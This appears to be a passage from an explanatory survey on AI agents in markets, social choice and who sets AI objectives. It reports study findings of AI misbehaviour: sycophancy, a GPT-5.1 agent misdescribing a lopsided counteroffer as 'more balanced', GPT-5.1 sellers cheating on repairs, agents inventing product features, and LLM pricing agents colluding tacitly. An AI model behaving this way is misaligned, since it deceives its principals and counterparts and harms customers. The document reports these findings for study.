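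Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. After the user stated an opinion on a true-or-false question, a small language model answered it 64 times, making a prediction each time. The researchers treated these 64 responses as the annotators' reports. The user's opinion changed the model's answers on 23% of the test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the user had stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, although the training never used the correct answers. The researchers trained each version only once and tested it on only 100 questions.

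Two of their other training runs ended with the model giving the same answer to everything. All the responses then score 0, so training has no signal to learn from and the model keeps giving that answer. The method can also give a model a good score for truthfully reporting a false belief, because it compares the model's answers only with one another.

The theory may not explain the improvement. A variant of the truth serum that makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups failed to reduce sycophancy. Another method, which requires no predictions but gives larger rewards for rarer answers, did reduce it. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers helps because honest responses are rare when a user's opinion sways most responses.

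## AI agents as participants in markets and negotiations

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace in December 2025 in which Anthropic's model Claude bargained for about seventy people. Each person told an AI agent what they wanted to buy or sell, what prices they hoped for and how to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, and the people then met to hand over the goods.

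Mechanism design predicts how markets turn out when participants understand the rules and pursue their own interests. Language models may fail to do either, so researchers have begun to test the classic mechanisms on them.

### What delegation adds

An AI agent that trades for someone can create a principal-agent problem, for example by misstating what its user wants. A strategyproof auction removes the reason to lie about the user's value for an item, but it can't correct an agent's mistake about that value. If a lamp is worth €60 to Ana and her agent thinks it is worth €90, the agent may win a second-price auction at €80 and leave her €20 worse off.

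The agent may also reveal too much. Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs both figures to know when to walk away. If the seller's agent learns the higher figure, it can hold out for nearly $1,000.

Some agents bargain badly. When Claude Sonnet 5 knew only its own side's value, it tried to accept an offer worse than no deal in 8.9% of bargaining sessions. In a trading game between two copies of the same model, pairs of GPT-6 Luna captured 69% of the possible gains and pairs of GPT-6 Sol captured 98%. These are joint gains, so they don't measure what a stronger model would take from a weaker one, but they make it plausible that people with cheaper agents will get worse deals.

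### Matching without prices

Schools and hospitals usually can't auction their places, so many use a matching mechanism instead. A matching is stable when no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to the match they got. Stability matters because two parties who prefer each other have a reason to make a private arrangement.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the best-known stable mechanism, deferred acceptance, in 1962. Suppose each school has one place. Students apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A school can drop the student it was holding if it prefers a new applicant.

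| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Boris | X | Y | Z |
| Chloe | X | Z | Y |
| School X | Ana | Chloe | Boris |
| School Y | Boris | Ana | Chloe |

Ana applies to Y, while Boris and Chloe apply to X, which rejects Boris. Boris then applies to Y, which drops Ana to take him. Ana applies to X, which drops Chloe, and Chloe goes to Z. Students can safely report their true preferences, because being rejected by a first choice doesn't hurt anyone's chances at the second. But Ana ends up at X and Boris at Y, and both would like to swap.

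Other mechanisms give up stability to allow this swap. In top trading cycles, Ana and Boris trade their priority at X and Y, and honesty is still the best strategy. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance reaches the same result by cancelling Chloe's application to X, which displaced Boris without getting her a place, but it isn't strategyproof. The Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final. X takes Chloe and Y takes Ana in the first round, so Boris ends up at Z, although he could have got into Y by falsely ranking it first.

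Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino tested these mechanisms on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). Each market had five AI agents on each side. They used five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everybody's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. For comparison, other agents negotiated freely by message for up to 30 rounds.

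Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time in every setting, while free negotiation between randomly paired agents did so at most 60% of the time. When agents could choose whom to talk to, the rate was below 70% in most settings, but 99% or 100% in three. Random serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a random order, was efficient for the applicants at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for randomly paired negotiation.

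| Mechanism | Strategyproof for applicants | Truthful AI agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |

The first two rows compare AI agents and people who had the same preferences and nearly the same instructions. The human figures in the other rows come from separate experiments, so they allow only a rough comparison.

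Strategyproofness alone does not explain how truthful the agents were. GPT-5.2 was more truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, which is not, but Gemini showed the reverse. A strategyproof rule guarantees that participants can't gain by lying, but they still have to realise this. Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither, so they may have been recalling textbook advice about famous mechanisms. Top trading cycles has a more complicated procedure, and Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether agents misunderstood the rules or tried too hard to outsmart them. Under three of the mechanisms, GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the market was about jobs than about high schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical.

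Lying usually helped under the Boston mechanism but often backfired under the efficiency-adjusted one. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for AI agents need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than markets for people. The Boston results support this, but the case is weaker for the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where the AI agents were more honest than people. The markets were also tiny. GPT-5.2 ran with its extra reasoning switched off, so a model that reasons at length might handle top trading cycles better.

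### Rules for a negotiation

More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard that Google announced in 2025 for messages between AI agents. It specifies how agents exchange offers but doesn't ensure that they reach a good deal. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether classic negotiation rules would help, using two small Llama models and 30 trials per condition.

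In the first task, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent the good it preferred produced a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally produced 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the agents negotiated freely and reached a deal, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 75%. A fixed format for offers raised Llama 4 Scout to 84% but left Llama 3.1 8B at 76%. Adding a program that checked messages against the rules made the results less variable but hardly changed average efficiency.

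The second task was a second-price auction with three bidders, whose two highest values for the item were 90 and 65. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with either model, so checking only who won would have shown no difference between the models. But in that bidder's role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. These errors were harmless because any bid above 65 won the item at a price of 65. A bid of 75 would have lost the item, worth 90, to a rival who bid 80, and a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss if a rival had bid 95.

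Albayaydh and Zhao also asked three agents to divide five tasks among themselves, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. They suspect the test was badly designed, since its conditions did not really differ. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than current models, so the auction is better evidence that models differ than it is evidence of how a current model would bid.

### How much each side should know

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten much newer models and varied how much information each agent had about the others. In their trading game, two agents with different stocks of two goods negotiated an exchange. Each agent was given its own values, and in some markets it was also given either the other agent's ranking of the goods or the other agent's exact values. The researchers ran 90 markets for each model at each level of information. In a separate auction, three buyers and three sellers each named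 a price once.

| Share of possible gains realised | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, trading | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, trading | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, auction | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7, auction | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 used the exact values to find better trades, and both sides gained. GPT-6 Sol already found good trades from the rankings, and used the exact values to demand a larger share. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. With ten goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

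The agents missed sales in the auctions because each tried to take more of the gain. Suppose an item is worth 90 to a buyer and costs a seller 50. They trade at the midpoint of their prices if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. If both name the same price, whether 55, 70 or 85, neither can gain by changing their price alone. With only one chance, the buyer may offer 60 while the seller asks 80, and they lose a trade worth 40. Erika and Peter missed sales of the piano because neither knew the other's value, but these agents knew the values. All six pairings of different models tested also did worse in auctions with exact values, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

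In one-to-one bargaining, knowing both sides' exact values could make agents more likely to agree but split the gains less equally. Grok 4.7 agents reached agreement in 80% of six-message negotiations when they knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and in 100% when they knew both values. But when they knew both values, the agent that spoke first did far better, with sellers taking 98.7% of the gains when they started and 17.4% when buyers started.

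Agents also misdescribed their offers. GPT-5.1 called one counteroffer "more balanced" although the change raised GPT-5.1's share from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected and got a more even deal.

Erdogan and colleagues found that a mediator given both sides' exact values could propose nearly optimal trades, which either side could refuse. Such a mediator would let a buyer's agent use the $1,000 limit without revealing it to the seller. But a real mediator would have to ask the agents for their values, which brings back the incentive to misreport them. The games are also simpler than most real negotiations, because the agents' values were fixed and the researchers knew them exactly.

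### Sellers who know more than buyers

A garage may say that a car needs an expensive repair, and the driver often can't tell, even afterwards, whether it did. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play four sellers and four buyers in a market of this kind. Half the problems were small and cost a seller 2 to fix, and the other half were big and cost 6. A buyer gained 10 if the seller fixed the problem, but had to pay even if the seller didn't. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

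If buyers can see which repair they got, prices can reveal a seller's incentives. If the small repair costs the seller 2 and the big one costs 6, a seller that charges 3 for the small repair and 7 for the big one earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. A seller that charges 3 and 6 earns 1 on the small repair and nothing on the big one, so it will always do the small repair. In theory, buyers choose the first seller. The GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked at how low the prices were, although the model had correctly answered every test question about the rules.

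In single-round markets with no rules against cheating, buyers stayed out, except when Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise the total payoff. When sellers were legally liable for fixing the problem, all the buyers took part. Over 16 rounds, falling prices attracted most buyers even without liability, but the cheating continued. The table compares these longer markets with an earlier experiment on people. Cheating here means doing the small repair on a big problem, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

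| | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, repair hidden | 73% | 100% | 2% |
| Efficiency, repair hidden | 13% | 47% | 89% |
| Cheating, repair visible | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| Efficiency, repair visible | 34% | 9% | 75% |

Making the repair visible helped people but made the market of AI agents with no stated goal much less efficient. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised total income when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered it when Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise their own payoff.

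The fairness instruction helped far more than either rule, but sellers must be willing to give it. With hidden repairs, fair sellers earned roughly nothing per round, while those with no stated goal earned about 2. With visible repairs, fair sellers earned slightly more than those with no stated goal, 0.85 against 0.69. A rule that did little by itself may therefore still be useful, because it makes honest agents worth deploying. The experiment used a single model, so other models may behave differently.

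Online marketplaces face a similar problem when AI agents write the product listings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated one with real product catalogues and four models. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of listings contained invented features even when the instructions demanded honesty. The platform in the simulation could not check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's reputation by

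c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity.

The threshold τ protects honest sellers. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%, an honest seller normally loses nothing. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less and complain less often about the same lie. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule and 91% under a flat penalty. The rule also protected buyers from agents that kept lying, because those agents' low reputations reduced their sales.

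The penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They invented far less only when a drop in reputation also triggered a short note telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. When the agents kept the note in memory, the invented share of the features they added fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 in the other two. A rational seller would respond to the penalty without the note. Merchants normally write their own agents' instructions, so a platform that relies on such notes needs their cooperation.

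### Price collusion

AI agents can also benefit their owners and harm customers by learning not to compete. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2020, using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that independent pricing programs of this kind can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating.

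A small example shows what can hold such prices up. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low one. A seller who undercuts the other earns 18 for one week, after which both charge the low price for good. If a seller values next week's profit at δ times this week's, keeping to the high price is worthwhile when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 5δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 8/13, or about 0.62. Two patient sellers can keep the price high without ever exchanging a message.

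Language models also seem prone to tacit collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, tested whether pricing agents built on them would reach collusive prices without instructions to collude. Erlei and Meub report that this study and later work on firms that choose how much to produce both found a tendency towards tacit collusion. *Institutional AI* describes another experiment, in which language-model firms with a memory of earlier rounds divided up the markets for several goods without communicating. It also cites work in which a platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

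These findings may not carry over fully to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, and finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the example, a seller with δ = 0.5 would undercut because undercutting is worth 23 and cooperating is worth 20, so one impatient seller is enough to bring the price down. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also studies collusion in markets where firms use different language models. But if many firms buy pricing agents from the same few developers, their agents could be more alike than the firms are.

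### The first welfare theorem

The best-known theoretical case for markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. It states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if a market exists for everything that matters, nobody can influence prices, and people always want a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose another possible allocation made Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana could not have afforded her new bundle of goods at the going prices, or she would have bought it. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, or they could have spent the difference on something better. The new allocation must therefore cost more in total. But firms already maximise profits at those prices, so the economy can't produce anything worth more.

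The step "she would have bought it" assumes that Ana does her own choosing. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem therefore needs a condition on autonomy once AI agents trade. Let W be the user's welfare from a purchase, U the score that the AI agent maximises, and D = U − W the gap between them. If the user's best affordable option is a and the agent picks b, then U(b) is at least U(a), so

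W(a) − W(b) ≤ D(b) − D(a).

Suppose a train ticket is worth 10 to Ana and a flight is worth 7, but her agent scores them 9 and 11. The gaps between the agent's scores and her values are −1 for the train and 4 for the flight. The agent books the flight, so she loses 3. Her loss can't exceed the difference between the two gaps, which is 5. If the gap were the same for every option, she would lose nothing, because the agent would rank the options as she does.

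Perrier proves that the theorem still holds if AI agents choose what their users would want, or if something such as liability or audits corrects the difference. The theorem also requires that nobody manipulates other people's beliefs or preferences without paying for the effect or facing rules against it, and that quality and origin can be verified. Finally, it requires a prior decision about whose welfare counts, which could in principle include that of some AI systems.

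Perrier accepts that these are familiar market failures but argues that AI makes them easier to cause and more common. That is plausible, but the theorem's conditions are so demanding that it seems more useful as a list of things to check than as a reason to trust markets of AI agents. Pricing agents that collude break the condition that nobody influences prices, and GPT-5.1's repair market breaks the condition that quality is verifiable. Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, which allows very unequal results. When Grok 4.7's sellers took 98.7% of the gains, the deals were still Pareto efficient, because any other price would have made one side worse off.

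## Who chooses the objective and the aggregation rule

The first welfare theorem applies only after someone has decided whose welfare counts. Every voting rule and auction also depends on such a decision, and for an AI system the developer usually makes it. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the popular approach of letting a system learn its values from society doesn't avoid this decision, because society has no single view to learn. The designer first has to choose who has standing (whose views count), how to measure their views and how to combine them.

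### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum's main example of standing is a self-driving car. Its passengers may want to arrive sooner, while everyone else would prefer less pollution. One study he cites found that energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. A car that learns only from its passengers gives nobody else standing. The designer also has to decide whether children, about a quarter of humanity if counted as those under 15, have standing. Sophisticated AI systems might deserve it too, but software is easy to copy, so the copies could outvote everyone else.

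People's views are hard to measure because they don't form one consistent set. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her questionnaire answers would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6% to infinity. At an annual rate of −6%, €100 of damage ten years from now counts as about €186 today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some researchers would instead ask what people would want after long reflection, but then someone has to decide how long they reflect and whether they do it alone or in a group.

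Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can go wrong with aggregation. It learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, so those who wrote more had more influence, and they taught it obscenities. If ten users send 1,000 messages each and 1,000 users send five each, the ten send two-thirds of the messages it learns from. Baum thinks giving each person one vote might have worked better, but a majority can then override a minority. Adding up the strength of people's views fails when two people hold opposing principles that neither will trade for anything.

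Developers can choose an aggregation rule without noticing, as when they train on comparisons and get a Borda count. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that alignment methods often combine people's values only implicitly.

### Why a vote can't settle these choices

People could vote on all three questions, but someone has to decide first who votes and how. Seth Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

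Choosing the rule raises the same problem. For the 100 annotators in the earlier example, majority rule picks response A, the favourite of 55, and the Borda count picks B, the favourite of the other 45. If the annotators vote on which rule to use, majority rule wins by 55 to 45, but only because a majority is enough to decide that vote. If replacing the developer's current rule required two-thirds of the votes, neither side would have enough, and the developer's rule would stay.

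Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recognises the risk of an endless regress and asks whether individuals or states should vote. Suppose 80% of people in a country of 100 million want strict limits on an AI system, as do 40% of people in each of two countries of 10 million. Strict limits would win with 73% of the vote if individuals voted, but would lose two to one if each state cast one vote according to its majority.

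Gabriel still sees a reason to vote. Experts can argue that a principle is justified, but a vote shows that people have endorsed it, which gives it legitimacy. He suggests using public debate to compare imperfect procedures, and agrees with Amartya Sen that a perfect one probably doesn't exist. That seems a reasonable way to stop the regress. Many democracies began with electorates we would now call unfair and later widened them.

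He also considers looking for principles that people with different moral views already share, such as human rights. But this approach also has a problem with standing, or whose views count. A review of 84 ethical codes for AI found that private companies had written the largest share, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

### Control by the people affected

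Kasy assumes that companies maximise profit, and infers that their managers will act ethically only where that is compatible with profit, for example to avoid a lawsuit or a boycott. He therefore looks for outside pressure from workers who can strike, campaigners and journalists who can draw public attention, and governments that can tax and legislate. He also wants the people a system affects to share control over its objective at many levels of society, as well as in national elections. They would need control over data and computing too, since choosing an objective achieves little if they can't get a system trained. Kasy expects shared control to produce better results, but he also values self-determination for its own sake. He objects that people who demand democracy in politics accept rule by owners at work.

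This is a reason to distrust owners who maximise profit, but it doesn't show that other people would do better with the same power. A union can speak for a company's workers, but its members' interests may conflict with those of customers or job seekers. A majority can also vote for something that hurts a minority badly, as in the health insurance example. People voting on a system's objective would know less about the system than the company does, so they would depend on the company or on independent auditors for the facts.

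Public processes also attract manipulation. If AI systems copy society's values, anyone who wants to influence the systems has a reason to change those values, or to change who belongs to society. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Seth Baum, 2024) examines ways people could do this, including extreme ones such as fertility policy and genocide. Some attempts to change values are welcome, such as a campaign against racism, so Baum would use ethics to separate good manipulation from bad, and governance to counter the bad. He also suggests considering alternatives to social choice.

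Companies can spend heavily on public debate. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group active in AI policy. Even if the group's aims are good, most people affected by AI couldn't afford to spend that much to be heard.

### Regulation and liability

A more familiar approach leaves companies in charge but changes what they may do, or what it costs them to cause harm. The safeguard from the earlier example costs €3 million and on average saves the developer €2 million and outsiders €4 million. A regulator could require it, but would need to know these numbers. The developer could claim that the safeguard costs €10 million, more than the €6 million it saves in total. Regulators who depend on an industry for information may also come to share its view of what is reasonable, which economists call regulatory capture.

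Liability requires less information in advance. If the developer has to compensate outsiders in full, it faces the whole €6 million loss and buys the safeguard, even if nobody else knows the safeguard's price. This fails when the harm is larger than the developer can pay for. Suppose the outsiders' expected loss of €4 million is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €4 billion disaster, and the developer would go bankrupt after paying €500 million. Its expected compensation bill is then only €0.5 million, so the safeguard would save it €2.5 million, which is less than the price. Someone must also prove what caused the harm, which may be feasible after a data breach but is very hard for political polarisation.

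Kasy thinks rules that only prevent the worst harms are insufficient. But regulation is more like his proposal than it seems, because a legislature that sets fines or safety standards also decides how much different people's losses count. Voters then control AI only indirectly, to the extent that they control the legislature.

### Competition and user choice

Competition can make aggregation unnecessary. If Ana likes a quiet feed and Boris likes politics, they can use different apps, and nobody has to design a feed that suits them both. They don't have to report their preferences to a planner either, because a company that serves them badly, for whatever reason, loses them as users.

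Competition protects users only from harms they notice and can escape. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out. Competition also gives influence mainly to customers. A self-driving car's passengers can buy a different model, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars are on the street, and a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's screening software. More competition would make such systems better aligned with the people who buy them, which may do little for anyone else.

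### Companies that govern themselves

Some companies try to build social goals into their own structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its board balance shareholders' financial interests with a public mission and the interests of people the company materially affects (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form still leaves directors accountable only to shareholders, so it added a trust with the power to choose directors.

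Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing shows who holds formal control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of shares.

| Holder | Votes | Financial rights from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% on almost everything, including directors the trust doesn't choose | None |
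| The trust, through one special share | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| Holders of ordinary shares | At most 49.9% between them | Yes |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google, through a separate class | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The filing warns ordinary shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Users have no vote as users, nor do the people whose jobs or data the models affect. Directors may take these groups' interests into account, but standing in Baum's sense means having one's own views counted.

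One argument for this structure is that investors who want a faster release can't outvote the founders, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. But the founders do, because they also own ordinary shares. After the listing in November, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over a model's safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

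Formal control also doesn't settle who makes a particular decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough, but a safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt the release. It is uncertain whether the committee could withstand pressure to back down. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, employees revolted, investors objected, and he returned four days later.

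Trustees and outside directors have the same information problem as regulators, since they learn about a model mostly from the people who built it. The public knows even less. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to disclose so little.

### Asking the public

Companies have also asked people how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans used the website Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two groups by opinion. To find statements that both groups supported, the organisers multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement.

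This score is a form of the Nash product. Suppose 90% of a group of 800 people support a statement, but only 20% of a group of 200 do. Overall support is 76%, but the score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher.

Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two lists overlapped by about half, and the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions. The experiment is valuable because it followed people's input through to a trained model. But the score removes statements on which the groups disagree, such as those about whether the common good should come before individual liberty, and an aggregation rule is most necessary for those questions.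 Anthropic also kept the decision whether to use the results in its products.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide that compared their views with the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. People largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control". But the company decides which results to act on, so a survey seems unlikely to achieve this.

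Newer exercises are larger but less directly connected to the models. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses from AI, while 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. It also used an automated interviewer to interview 81,000 Claude users worldwide. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and *Inviting hard questions* (Anthropic, 2026) asks the public what worries them about AI.

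All of this input is advisory. To make it binding, a company would have to specify in advance which decision the result determines, and give someone outside the company the power to enforce it. There seems to be demand for some outside control, since only 15% of Americans told Anthropic that they trust AI companies to decide for themselves how to develop and use AI. But people might answer differently if the result changed the model, because they would have more reason to exaggerate their views or organise others. They have little reason to misreport their views in a survey that the company may ignore.

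### Using AI to write statements and rules

Two experiments at Google DeepMind used AI to help find a compromise. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described one of them, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

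In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The results also held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. This is good evidence that AI can help people find wording they can agree on, which is slow work for human mediators. But the researchers chose the questions, the participants and the voting rule, and agreeing on a statement is easier than accepting a policy that costs you money. Whoever runs the system could also influence the outcome through the drafts it offers, much as whoever sets the order of votes can when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

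In the other experiment, Democratic AI, people did have money at stake. Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game in which some players started with more than others. Players chose how much to put into a shared fund, the fund grew, and a rule divided it among them.

Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and three start with 4 each. The rich player and two of the poor ones invest half their coins, the third poor player invests nothing, and the fund grows by 60%, from 9 to 14.4. An equal split gives everyone 3.6, including the player who invested nothing. Paying in proportion to coins invested gives the rich player 8, the two poor investors 3.2 each and the third poor player nothing. Paying in proportion to the share of their own coins that players invested gives each investor 4.8, which rewards effort without favouring the rich.

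Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for a rule that would win votes, training it on simulated players who imitated real ones. The rule reduced the initial inequality and gave little to people who invested little. It won majority votes against rules that humans had designed. However, the researchers chose winning a majority as the objective, and three poor players can outvote one rich one. In a group with three rich players, the same objective could reward a rule that favoured them.

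### A say at every stage

Bachmann and colleagues argue that collective decisions arise throughout an AI system's development, and that asking people only about a finished chatbot's answers comes too late to influence many of those decisions. They list whether to build the system, which data, labels, architecture, training objective and fine-tuning to use, whether to deploy it, and how it should behave in use, and they match many of these decisions to existing voting methods. For a system that filters job applications, people could choose a few measures of bias by a method that represents different groups, then set the maximum acceptable level for each at the median of their votes. The developer couldn't deploy a system that exceeded any of these limits.

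They also propose a way to test whether a deployed system responds to people's input. They treat it as a function

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ),

where X is a request, Y is the answer, and each P is one stakeholder's stated preferences about answers. One condition, participation, requires that nobody gets an answer they like less because they stated their preferences. An auditor could run the system with and without each person's input and count how often this holds. Another test compares the answer with the one the system gives when it ignores everybody. If all the stakeholders prefer the answer that ignores them, something has gone wrong.

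Some standard conditions fit this setting badly. Anonymity requires a system to treat everyone's input alike. A system can meet this requirement by ignoring everyone, but not if it gives more weight to the people it affects most. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic process to set such weights, perhaps through a council advised by experts, but that leaves open who chooses the council.

The proposal is a framework for analysis and includes no experiments or designs for particular institutions. In their model of a deployed system, Bachmann and colleagues exclude the developer from the stakeholders because the developer ultimately decides what f is. A developer could therefore score well on every test and still be free to change the system afterwards, unless a law or contract gave the people affected a right to stop the change.
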